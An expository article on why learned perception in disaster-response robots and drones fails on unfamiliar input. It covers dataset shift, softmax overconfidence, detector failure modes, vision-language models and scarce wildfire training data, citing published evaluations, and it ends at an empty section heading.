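# Robot perception in disasters: how a system should behave when it meets what it was never trained on

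## Learned perception on disaster robots and the limits of training data

Emergency services use robots, most visibly small drones, to inspect places that people can reach only slowly or at great risk, such as burning hillsides and flooded streets. Agencies have flown drones in at least 16 documented disasters, including Hurricane Katrina, according to Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*. The cameras produce more imagery than anyone on the scene can examine. Drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day and often had to physically carry it out of the area, according to Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*.

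Software that labels the images automatically is the obvious remedy. Current versions learn from examples, and their accuracy depends on new images resembling those examples. Many images from disasters do not, and the resulting errors have worse consequences when a robot steers by its own labels than when a person reads them on a map.

### From camera to motors

*State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression* (Acar and Baydemir, 2026) describes a reference design for turning images into movement. Suppose a drone is hovering near a wildfire. Its colour and thermal cameras each take a frame, and the electronics timestamp both frames so that later stages can match them to the drone's position at that instant. A small onboard computer then runs an object detector on the frames. The detector is a neural network that outputs a list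 of rectangles, each with a class name (flame, smoke, vehicle) and a confidence number between 0 and 1.

Object detectors in the widely used YOLO family take 15 to 35 milliseconds per frame on an embedded processor. Acar and Baydemir give the detectors' mean average precision as 0.82 to 0.90. This accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false detections.

The next stage uses the aircraft's position, altitude and orientation to convert the rectangle in the image into fire coordinates on a map. A mission planner uses these coordinates to compute a route around obstacles as a series of waypoints, which the flight controller turns into signals to the motors. Meanwhile, a radio link carries the detection to a ground station, where a human operator can approve or override.

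The planner and the operator both act on the detector's output, but at different speeds. Acar and Baydemir distinguish three things that engineers call "real-time". The network's own computation takes tens of milliseconds. Capturing an image, processing it and triggering an event on board takes from under a second to a few seconds. Notifying a person takes seconds to tens of seconds, depending on the connection. An override that arrives ten seconds late does little if the drone has already turned towards a gap in the smoke that the detector reported by mistake.

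This design combines published components, and according to the review, autonomous intervention is mostly at the research stage. As recently as 2019, *Smoke Sky* described fire crews whose drone pilots interpreted thermal images by eye, without software to turn them into maps for real-time decisions.

Texas A&M University ran a damage-assessment system after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024 that was, to its developers' knowledge, the first of its kind in operational use. It linked perception to action much less directly than the fire drone does. Mapping software stitched the drone's photographs into one large georeferenced image. A model then assigned a damage label to each building outline, and the team converted the labels into files for emergency managers. The model processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. People inspected every output before it went out, which gave the system a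 margin for error that the fire drone's planner does not have.

### What a test score measures

A detector contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, people mark the correct answer on each of many images, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters to make the detector's answers match the marks as closely as it can. For the hurricane model, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings from ten past disasters.

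In the usual notation x is an input (here an image), y is its correct label, and the training data are N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N). The theory treats each pair as an independent draw from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting that image together with that label. Nobody can write this distribution down. It is whatever process of storms, flights and cameras produced the dataset, and engineers have only a finite sample of it. Training searches for a model f that makes the average error small:

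(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Engineers then compute the same average on images they held back from training. If the mission's images also come from p(x, y), this second average is a fair estimate of the error in the field.

The forecast fails when its condition is not met. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, trace the problem to the common practice of splitting one dataset into training and test sets. Both sets then come from the same distribution, so a good test score is no evidence of how a robot will perform elsewhere. Most networks also rely on what the survey calls a closed-world assumption, that every input belongs to one of the known categories.

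A stricter test excludes entire disasters from the training data. Manzini and colleagues trained on four hurricanes, a volcanic eruption and a building collapse, then tested on 4,092 buildings from two other hurricanes, a wildfire and a tornado outbreak. Their best model reached a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1, penalizes both false and missed labels, and weights all five damage classes equally. The score reflects both the difficulty of the task and the unfamiliarity of the disasters, so it does not show how much unfamiliarity alone reduced performance. It is still a better guide to performance in a new disaster than a score on held-out images from the disasters used in training.

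### How the mission's data can differ

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution. It helps to split that distribution, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x), the mix of inputs, while p(y | x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. For example, smoke may dim a familiar street without changing the correct label for a car in it. In one measured case from the hurricane deployments, the shift came from image resolution rather than weather. The field team reduced imagery of Dekle Beach, Florida, to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, far coarser than the training images, to send it over a poor wireless link. When the full-resolution version arrived later, Manzini and colleagues found that the same model gave a different label to 82.6% of the buildings. This figure measures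 disagreement between the two runs, not an error rate, though the team had already judged the low-resolution output invalid and withheld it. The case does not fit the definition exactly, because p(y | x) also changes once an image is too coarse or too smoky to determine the label. Several labels are then plausible for the same pixels.

**Label shift** is a change in p(y), how common each label is, while each class goes on looking the same. Debby came ashore as a Category 1 storm and Helene as a Category 4, and the buildings assessed after Helene received higher damage classes. If someone knows the new frequencies, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

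p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · p_new(y) / p_old(y)

A model trained on equal numbers of damaged and undamaged houses might give a house a 70% chance of being damaged. In a mild storm that damages one house in ten, the corrected figure is about 21%, but nobody knows the damage rate on the first day. The hurricane team, for example, deliberately sampled its training images so that the five damage classes were about equally common, a mix that no real storm is likely to match.

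**Concept shift** is a change in p(y | x), the meaning of the labels. If an agency redefines "major damage" between seasons, the correct label for the same photograph can change. Existing data already contain a milder version. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, compared labels for 15,814 buildings that annotators had assessed from both drone and satellite images, using one damage scale. The labels disagreed for 29.02% of the buildings. The images differ too, so this is not purely a change of meaning, but it shows that "minor damage" in a dataset means damage that looks minor from a particular height. Neither set of labels had been checked against inspections on the ground, so both may contain errors. After Hurricane Laura, owners lost repairable houses to demolition because people had misread damage in drone images.

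**A new class** is a kind of object or event for which the model has no label. Whether a burned house counts as one depends on the list of labels. A scale from "no damage" to "destroyed" covers it, even if no training image shows a destroyed house that looks like that. A model whose only building labels are "flooded" and "not flooded" has no correct label for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates label shift with the arrival of a new class, but the two are worth distinguishing because reweighting can correct for a change in label frequencies but cannot add a missing label.

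In the field these changes occur together, and a robot can do little to tell them apart because its images come without correct labels. If rubble fills more of the frames, there may be more rubble, or the drone may be flying lower. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states formally that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

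### Populations and single predictions

All of these definitions describe populations of inputs, but a drone about to fly between two trees has to act on a single image. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, treat these as two complementary views. The first, distributional shift, compares p_train(x, y) with p_test(x, y) and suits statements about average error. The second, which they call functional uncertainty, concerns where a particular trained model f is competent, and so whether to rely on a given prediction.

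A model can fail even when the data it meets in use follow the same distribution as its training data, because a finite sample misses rare things. Suppose one building in 20,000 has some unusual construction. The hurricane training set has 17,624 building labels. If these were independent draws, the chance that none of them had that construction would be (1 − 1/20,000)^17,624, or about 41%. Real buildings are clustered in neighbourhoods, so the draws are not independent, which makes the coverage worse. An unusual building may also look ordinary. Storm surge can gut a house's ground floor and leave the roof whole, so that from above it resembles thousands of undamaged houses.

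An unfamiliar input may not matter. Sinha and colleagues imagine a delivery drone whose detector misses a distant bird of an unknown species, and compare that with missing a nearby tree. Missing the tree causes a crash, even though the bird is the more unfamiliar object. The harm from a wrong label depends on how the planner uses it, so they suggest measuring competence by a downstream result, such as how well the drone lands, as well as by label accuracy.

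Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot's inputs are correlated in time. Engineers train on shuffled images from many days and kinds of weather, but a single trip usually has only one kind of weather. A detector could be right on 95% of a mixed test set and fail only on the 5% of images with heavy smoke. Its record over many missions would look excellent, but on a mission in heavy smoke it would be wrong on every frame, and taking a second picture would not help.

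### Operating limits and the gaps inside them

Engineers deal with part of this in advance by writing down the conditions, such as altitude, visibility and terrain, for which they approve a system. These operating limits are formally called its operational design domain. Under the approach to AI assurance taken by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, developers must supply evidence that the system works safely and reliably within that domain, but they give no assurance about how it works outside it.

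There are still gaps inside it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three regions where a model is unreliable, using the example of a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car. The fire-drone cases below are counterparts added for illustration.

| Region | Traffic-sign detector | Fire drone | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating limits | A Chinese sign, for a car built for Europe | A night flight by a drone approved for daylight | Staying out, or a new approval |
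| Inside the limits, missing or nearly missing from the data | A rare sign found in only a few training images | Burning peat, when the training fires were all in forest | More data |
| In the data, but badly learned | A sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings | Sun glare on metal roofs, which the model still labels as flame | Different training or a different model |

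The regions also differ in how easily a robot could detect that it has entered them. A clock or a visibility sensor can catch some breaches of the operating limits without consulting the neural network. For burning peat, a measure of how unfamiliar an image is might rise in time. The glare on the roof is harder to detect because the training set contains similar images. Hodge and colleagues call all three regions out-of-distribution in one sense or another, and Sinha and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed definition. For a robot, it is more useful to call an input out-of-distribution only when it is so unlike the training data that the model's measured accuracy is no longer a guide to how reliable its answer is. Under that definition, the glare causes an ordinary error, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may well miss it.

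Between missions, more data and better training shrink these gaps. During a mission the model is usually fixed, meaning that its parameters do not change. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned AI", which is static in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. Developers can examine a static version before it flies, and examine any retrained successor in the same way. They cannot qualify each version of a system that changes in flight, and the roadmap leaves that case to further research.

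Freezing the model before flight allows engineers to test the exact version that will fly, but any gap in the model at take-off is still there when the drone meets smoke. The drone cannot wait for an updated model or simply hover, because hovering drains the battery and may keep the aircraft in rising heat. As Sinha and colleagues write, "A robot must always choose an action to take". The problem is how to choose well when the input is new and the model that interprets it cannot change.

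## How a trained classifier fails on unfamiliar input

A classifier on a drone assigns a label to every image, often with a high confidence score, even when the image is unlike anything in its training data. This happens partly because of the arithmetic in the network's last step and partly because the earlier layers learned only what helped to tell the training labels apart.

### How scores become confidence

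For an input x, a classifier with K labels computes K scores, f₁(x), …, f_K(x), which can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into confidences:

p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the confidences add up to 1. All of the probability therefore goes to labels on the list, even when the input shows an object that is not on it.

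Suppose the labels are person, vehicle and background, and an image produces the scores (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so "person" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Multiply the scores by four, to (8, 4, 0), and "person" gets 0.98, although the order of the labels is the same. Only the gaps between scores matter, so (−8, −9, −10) also gives "person" 0.67, even if such low scores mean the image contains little evidence for any of the three labels. A confidence of 0.98 shows that "person" scored well ahead of the other labels, but the image may not resemble the training images of people.

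Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, write out the condition hidden in that number. Let D be the event that the image comes from the training distribution. The softmax estimates P(y = c | x, D), the probability of label c given the image and given D. The probability that the answer is right is then at least

P(y = c | x, D) · P(D | x)

If the first factor is 0.98 but the second is 0.1, the guarantee shrinks to about 0.10. The softmax does not estimate the second factor.

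In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, then tested it on photographs of cars and flowers. The network averaged 93.4% accuracy across the leaf classes, but its confidence did not reliably separate leaves from the unfamiliar images. Shah measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random leaf photograph gets higher confidence than a random car or flower photograph. Perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Confidence scored 0.482 for cars and 0.415 for flowers, so a flower was more likely than not to get higher confidence than an apple leaf.

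Shah then replaced the softmax with five separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each class, so that all five could be low at once. The AUROC rose to 0.751 for cars and 0.794 for flowers, and accuracy on leaves rose slightly. Making the class scores add up to a fixed total was evidently part of the problem, but not all of it, since a car still scored higher than a leaf in about a quarter of comparisons.

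Engineers can reintroduce competition between classes by accident. In *Don't Blindly Trust Your CNN*, Howard, Barrett and Kunze describe robots for planetary exploration and nuclear decommissioning that run one network per class, then divide each output by the sum of all of them. That division turns three weak outputs of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 into 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Their design adds a separate novelty value to the sum, so the known classes' probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. The full system flagged unknown classes and misclassifications with a precision of up to 67%, so at best about two flags in three were right.

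### Confidence far from the training data

Confidence can even grow as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for a large family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the scores are a linear function of the input, f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row of weights per label and a holds one constant per label.

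Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The line of inputs αx crosses a finite number of regions, and because the regions are convex it cannot leave one and come back. It must therefore end in a region that it never leaves. In that last region, the gap between the leading label k and any rival l is

f_k(αx) − f_l(αx) = α(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l)

where v_k and v_l are rows of V. The gap grows without limit as α grows, just as multiplying (2, 1, 0) by four widened the gaps in the earlier example, and the confidence in label k approaches 1.

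The theorem applies to networks whose units are ReLUs or a close variant called leaky ReLUs, and it allows convolutions, pooling and skip connections. No region may have two identical rows in V, because those two labels could then stay tied however far the input is scaled. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. The result holds for almost every direction x, but it requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to camera images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. "Far away" here also means only that an input has been scaled up, as when the pixel values of a familiar house are multiplied by ten, whereas a collapsed house differs from a familiar one in other ways.

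Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until each of four networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. The typical factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they brought the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the networks still classified more than 98% of them with over 95% confidence.

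Real photographs gave a milder result. A network trained on ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.738 on photographs of classrooms. Confidence fell, but the ranges overlapped so much that a threshold accepting 95% of the familiar images would also have accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce confidence, does not help in the theorem's setting because the gap still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues proved that a different architecture, the radial basis function network, approaches equal confidence in every label far from the training data. Its scores depend on the distance to stored training examples. They also trained ordinary networks to give equal confidences on noise. This worked on noise but did little for similar-looking photographs. Average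 confidence on the classrooms went from 0.738 to 0.745. At about the same time, other researchers proposed training on real unrelated photographs instead of noise. In 2026, Shah's apple-leaf network still had the basic weakness without such training, but adding it raised the AUROC from 0.482 to 0.873 for cars and from 0.415 to 0.826 for flowers.

### Background cues and lost detail

The softmax computes its output only from the features that the earlier layers extract. Training reinforces any pattern that helps separate the labels, even if the pattern isn't part of the object. If most vehicles in the training images stand on roads, asphalt becomes useful evidence for "vehicle". In a flood, water covers the asphalt and all but the roofs of the cars, so the classifier loses that evidence.

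Detectors depend on where an object is as well as what it is. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) placed random generated objects in photographs of streets, making 2,000 versions of each selected scene. The detectors' misses clustered in particular parts of the picture. In one scene, objects in the lower right corner were extremely hard for the detectors to find, while other areas had no misses. Lighting or contrast in those areas could explain some of this, so the result is not conclusive evidence that detectors rely on context.

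Image processing also removes detail. If software shrinks a drone frame from 4,000 pixels wide to 640 before running the network, a person 40 pixels wide becomes about 6 pixels wide. Hands and clothing blur into a patch that could fit several labels, and the network's own layers usually reduce the resolution further. Low contrast has a similar effect. In *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025), a detector for indoor scenes missed a white curtain and a white sofa, which had flat shapes, little texture and, in places, too much light. Smoke and ash may make objects outdoors similarly hard to detect, though this test did not include them.

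Known objects can also take unfamiliar forms. In *DASH*, a 2025 paper on vision-language models that report objects that aren't there, an object detector failed to recognise plush mice and coloured eggs even though it was searching for "mouse" and "egg". A burned-out car poses a similar problem for a detector trained on intact cars.

### Two ways for a detector to fail

Developers train an object detector to draw boxes around the known classes and ignore everything else. They then discard boxes with a confidence below a threshold, usually the one that gave the best mean average precision on familiar test images. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains, the detector can therefore make two errors with an unknown object. It may give the object a known label with a confidence above the threshold, or ignore it.

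A detector on a fire drone might label a hot rock "person". This could send a crew to the wrong place, but an operator or a second sensor can check the position of the box. The detector might also miss a casualty whose foil blanket looks like cold ground to the thermal camera. It then outputs no box, just as it would for empty ground, so an alarm that uses only the list of boxes cannot tell the two situations apart. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes detectors as failing silently in this way. Without a monitor, the paper's test detector found only 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs.

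A detector's first error is often to give an unfamiliar object the label of a known one it resembles. In *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024), a standard detector with no label for goats or beds called a goat a cow and a bed a sofa. In *NEST* (2026), Zhang, Gao and colleagues traced 15,704 objects from classes missing from a detector's 20 labels through each stage of its computation. The detector placed a well-fitting box on 67.3% of them and gave every one of those boxes a known label. For example, it labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases.

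Adding a "not known" label on its own turned most of these errors into misses, and the detector reported only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It kept only the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, and most of those contained only background. The typical "not known" score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because an unknown object resembles some known class, as a zebra resembles a horse, while background resembles none of them.

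Zhang and colleagues then ranked the boxes by how well each seemed to fit an object of any kind. This raised the share of unknown objects found to 43.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the known classes. The team also tried to assign unknown objects to broader categories, because "vehicle" is more useful to a planner than "unknown". In a test with 60 known classes and 20 unknown ones, the system chose the right category for about half of the unknown objects it found, or 27% of all the unknown objects.

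A detector that reports unknown objects may also report many that are not there. *DualMem* (2026) found that, for three such detectors, fewer than 10% of the "unknown" boxes landed on the benchmark's unknown objects, while 46% to 71% landed on background. The benchmark counts anything outside its list of classes as background, so some of those boxes may have contained real objects. Even so, an operator would soon have reason to ignore these alarms.

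When a system filters its input in stages, later stages cannot recover what an earlier one drops. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) follows missed targets through one such system, which filters aerial footage. One target never produced a track, so no later stage could examine it. Another, a black pickup parked across the end of a driveway, produced a track but failed a test of how unusual it was for its location, scoring 0.129 against a threshold of 0.55. The system counted visits to each patch of ground, and the pickup raised the count for its own patch throughout the flight. A system could come to treat a casualty lying still as normal in the same way, though this mechanism only affects systems that update themselves in flight.

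### Why several models can share one mistake

Engineers often average the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble, to depend less on any single one. The networks are usually trained on the same data from different random starting values. Suppose three networks assign confidences of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) to the labels person, vehicle and background. The average is 0.33 for each label, and the disagreement is a useful warning. But if all three give "person" 0.98, the average is also 0.98, however strange the image is.

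Dropout is a variant that needs only one trained network. The software runs the network several times on the same input, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and compares the slightly different answers.

Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, but not errors they share. The members of an ensemble learn from the same images with the same list of labels. If the training images mostly show vehicles on roads, every member can learn the same shortcut. Dropout produces versions that are even more alike, since they all come from one set of trained parameters.

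The case for ensembles looks weaker now than it did in 2021. That year, a survey by Rahman and colleagues cited one study that recommended ensembles for safety-critical robots and another in which they did well against other ways of estimating uncertainty. Three years later, Pohland and Tomlin got mixed results with them on three sets of images, each with one kind of scene or sign held back from training. The numbers below are AUROC values for separating correctly classified familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

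| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Single network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninhabited moon | Inhabited moon | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Speed limit signs, 30 km/h and above | 20 km/h signs | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Forest and grass in a park | The park's pavilion | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

On average, the ensemble helped most in the park, but at least one pavilion image in twenty still scored about as high as the most confident correct answers. To catch 95% of the pavilion images, Pohland and Tomlin would have had to reject essentially every correctly classified image too. Neither the ensemble nor dropout consistently beat the single network, and both were slow. The ensemble's reported computation time ranged from 0.05 to 1.5 seconds and dropout's from 0.2 to 6.8 seconds, whereas a drone's detector may have only a few hundredths of a second per frame.

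### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from very large collections of images with accompanying text, don't need a fixed list of labels. The simplest ones convert an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measure how closely the lists match, so a user can add the label "overturned tanker" by typing it. Open-vocabulary detectors do this for parts of an image, and larger models such as GPT-4o answer questions about a picture in words. These systems recognise far more things than a three-label classifier. Judging by evidence from 2025 and 2026, they reduce the problem of missing labels, but much of the remaining problem comes from the training data and the wording of the prompt.

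*Identifying the Unknown* (2026) notes that prompted detectors still need the user to supply a list of classes. If nobody on a flood team thinks to type "propane tank", the detector won't search for one. One prompt-free method is still limited to a fixed vocabulary of 4,585 tags.

A broad prompt such as "vehicle" or "obstacle" may not solve this problem, because it can make detection less accurate. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) compared broad prompts with wordings equivalent to the class name. On everyday photographs, broad prompts reduced the average precision of the detector OWLv2 from 0.787 to 0.299 and that of Grounding DINO from 0.752 to 0.564. The true loss is smaller than these figures because the benchmark scores broad prompts against narrower labels, so a correct box around a truck can count as an error when the expected class is "car". In the tests with generated objects in street scenes,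 every model's results also depended strongly on the prompt.

Recognition is uneven even when the prompt names the right thing. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 image-text matching models on 560 phrases and 30,752 images, chosen to lie far from common categories. A model counted as recognising a concept if its score for the match between image and phrase exceeded a threshold, set for each model so that only about 5% of unrelated images would exceed it for any phrase. Recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset.

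Newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. On the harder subset, the average was 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025. Luo and colleagues used one of the older models, CLIP, to pick the harder images, which may have lowered the scores of closely related models. Image generators made about half of the full set, and the team left in some wrongly retrieved web images at the first check. The absolute percentages are therefore less informative than the wide spread between models.

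*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on common objects in photographs of everyday and driving scenes. Its hard cases are objects that two older models had failed to link to the image, either because the object had little to do with the main scene or because it had an unusual form. Ten larger models answered whether the image contained the object and, separately, whether it did not, so always saying "yes" would score only 50%. GPT-4o scored 91.95% on ordinary pairs of images and objects and 65.13% on the hard ones. On the hard pairs, LLaVA-NeXT, a smaller open model, said "yes" only 41.46% of the time when "yes" was the correct answer. Wrongly answering "no" matters most when the object is a person whom a rescue team is looking for.

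The categories were common, so a longer vocabulary would not have helped. But the selection deliberately favoured hard cases, and some objects may simply have been small or partly hidden. Most of the ten models date from around 2024, and newer ones may well score higher. When Lin and colleagues asked the models to work through each image step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.54% to 73.45%, but GPT-4o's fell on both sets, by almost 14 points on the ordinary one.

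## Why fires and other disasters are hard to cover in training data

More varied training images would prevent many of these errors. Engineers can collect more images of ordinary street scenes by driving down more streets. Disasters are much harder to photograph in advance, because authorities close the sites, the scenes change within minutes, and each event has a different combination of weather, terrain and damage. Wildland fire presents all of these problems, and its smoke and heat also interfere with the cameras.

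### What cameras record over a fire

Smoke scatters visible light, so a colour camera above a fire may record little except haze. *WIT-UAS* (Jong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes using drones to photograph fire crews and their vehicles at three planned burns in Pennsylvania. At the only burn where the drone carried a colour camera, heavy smoke hid the ground in most of the colour images. Smoke in front of the sun also tinted the whole scene orange, causing a covariate shift even where the view was clear.

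Long-wave infrared radiation passes through smoke more easily than visible light does, so fire researchers prefer thermal cameras. *FlameVQA* (2026), a set of questions about drone images of fires, includes cases where dense smoke hides the flames but hot spots stand out in the temperature data. Thermal imaging is still difficult because the fire is so much hotter than everything else in the image. *FLAME 3 Dataset* (Hopkins, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) reports that wildfire flames typically reach 800 to 1,000 °C. The drone cameras used in that work measure up to about 450 to 550 °C, or only 150 °C in a more sensitive mode, and record anything hotter as the maximum.

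Software usually converts the temperatures to 256 brightness levels, which can erase small differences. If temperatures on a hillside range from 0 to 40 °C and the levels are spaced evenly, a person whose clothing is 8 °C warmer than the ground appears about 50 levels brighter. If a fire stretches the range to 650 °C, the difference shrinks to about 3 levels.

Hot ground causes a different error, because a glowing stump can resemble a person or an engine in size and temperature. Large pieces of wood can smoulder for hours or days after the flames have passed. Jong and colleagues' crew used a warm piece of cardboard as a take-off pad, which appears as a bright square in some of the thermal images.

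Thermal cameras also have far fewer pixels than colour cameras. From 122 metres, the usual legal ceiling for drones in the United States, each thermal pixel in Hopkins and colleagues' images covers about 17.6 centimetres of ground. A person half a metre across the shoulders is then about three pixels wide, which a branch can easily cover. At one of the Pennsylvania burns, bare branches hid much of the ground even though half the leaves had fallen. The people labelling those images relied on context, such as knowing that fire setters walk ahead of the flames. They also relied on movement between frames, which a detector that examines each frame separately cannot use.

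The scene also changes during a flight. Prescribed fires, which land managers light to burn off dead vegetation, typically advance through surface fuels at 0.1 to 1 metre a minute. At the faster rate, the front moves 30 metres in a half-hour flight. Wildfires can spread much faster. The ground a fire crosses changes from grass to flame to black ash with hot spots, so an image from take-off may no longer show what the same place looks like at landing.

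### Why the data come mostly from mild fires

Few researchers can fly over a wildfire, because firefighting and crew safety take priority over data collection. Most of the drone footage comes from government programmes or approved contractors. Researchers therefore go to prescribed burns, but access to these is also limited. Jong and colleagues needed a permit from the Pennsylvania Game Commission, and the burns could take place only in spring and autumn, far from cities and in suitable wind and humidity. Hopkins and colleagues note that burn managers give short notice because they wait for the right weather, and that they may restrict flights once the fire is burning.

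Land managers choose those conditions to keep the fire mild. The vegetation is usually damper than in a wildfire, and Hopkins and colleagues typically observed temperatures of 55 to 650 °C. They describe one of their six burns as a "very low intensity creeping fire". Jong and colleagues consider prescribed burns a close replication of wildfires. That may be true of how a truck looks on a forest road, but it is less convincing for flame temperature, smoke plumes and speed of spread, which managers try to limit.

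A dataset can also contain many images of very few fires. The first FLAME dataset, published in 2020, has 47,992 video frames from a single prescribed burn. FLAME 3 has fewer images, 13,997, but they cover six burns in pine forest, grassland, sagebrush and oak woodland. New datasets do not always add new fires. *FlameVQA*, for example, reuses images from three of the six FLAME 3 burns. The drone datasets surveyed in *WildFireVQA* (2026) largely show prescribed burns.

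Storm and flood data have the same weakness. Manzini and colleagues found only two earlier drone datasets for building damage whose images all came from real response operations. Each covers a single hurricane, Harvey in FloodNet and Michael in RescueNet.

### A detector for people near fire

WIT-UAS is a dataset for detecting people and vehicles near fires. Its developers knew of no other public dataset for this task. They took one thermal frame per second from flights in autumn 2021, spring 2022 and autumn 2022, for a total of 6,951 images (though the counts for individual sites add up to 7,080). Only 2,062 images contain labelled objects, with 5,030 labels for vehicles and 1,542 for people. The number of distinct objects is much smaller, because the same truck or firefighter can appear in many frames.

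Jong and colleagues trained a detector called SSD300 on these images, on thermal drone images of a city, or on both. The table gives its mean average precision on test images of each kind.

| Training images | Urban test images | Fire test images |
|---|---|---|
| Urban only | 0.440 | 0.055 |
| Fire only | 0.138 | 0.310 |
| Both | 0.562 | 0.311 |

The detector trained on urban images scored seven-eighths lower on images of the fire. In the example images, it labelled hot spots as people and cars. The two datasets also differ in vegetation, cameras and flights, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the fire.

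Adding urban images to the training data barely changed the score on fires, from 0.310 to 0.311. A second detector, YOLOv3, did worse on fires when trained on both sets (0.017) than on fire images alone (0.069). YOLOv3 may have been badly tuned, since it reached only 0.219 even when Jong and colleagues trained and tested it on urban images. Still, the results give little reason to expect that many ordinary images can make up for a shortage of fire images.

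The evaluation kept detections with a confidence as low as 0.01, or 1%. A threshold this low is normal for computing mean average precision, which summarises performance over many possible thresholds. However, that score does not show how many false alarms an operator would see at a practical threshold such as 0.5. Jong and colleagues report that adding fire images greatly reduced false alarms, but they support this with example images rather than a count.

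The bigger limitation is the choice of test images. Jong and colleagues divided the images into groups of ten, randomly assigned one or two from each group to validation or testing, and trained on the rest. Since the frames were one second apart, the training set usually included a frame taken moments before or after each test image, with the same trees, trucks and camera. The score of 0.311 therefore measures performance on new frames from flights already used in training. That score is already low, and a detector would probably do worse at a new fire.

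### Tests on fires left out of training

Hopkins and colleagues ran the stricter kind of test, though on an easier task. They trained a small network to decide whether an image contained fire, then tested it on 430 images from two burns they had kept out of training. Half the images showed fire, so guessing would score 50%.

Seven versions of the network trained on colour images, each using a different combination of the three FLAME datasets. They scored 97.5% to 100% on validation images and 40.0% to 60.7% on the two new burns. Hopkins and colleagues had drawn the validation images at random from the training videos, so a network could do well by memorising a site's soil and vegetation. Adding the 53,451 image pairs of FLAME 2 to the other two datasets reduced accuracy on the new burns from 60.7% to 54.2%.

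The version trained only on FLAME 3 detected 96.3% of the fire images, a rate Hopkins and colleagues call exceptional. But it also labelled about 83% of the images without fire as fire, so an operator would learn little from its alarms.

Thermal images gave a very different result, with the network trained on FLAME 3 temperature data scoring 98.4% on the new burns. This was partly because temperature had also produced most of the labels. An image whose hottest pixel was below about 80 °C was generally labeled "no fire" and one above about 200 °C "fire", and the team reviewed or excluded those in between. The network therefore only had to learn a rule close to the one used for labeling, and some of the difficult images had already been removed. The reported scores are also the best from each 80-epoch run, which may overstate the performance of all the models.

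What a model learns from thermal images of one burn seems to transfer to another much better than what it learns from colour images. This helps a drone find the fire but not necessarily the crew, because the heat that makes flames easy to detect also masks the people beside them.

Other tests across datasets give less extreme results, which vary widely. In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026), the best classifier trained on one collection reached an F1 score of 86.4% on another, while the scores of smaller networks and transformers fell further. In *Eyes on the Environment* (2025), detectors trained on one fire dataset mostly scored below 50% on the others. How much accuracy a fire detector loses at a new fire depends on the datasets, the task and the model.

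### When the response changes the images

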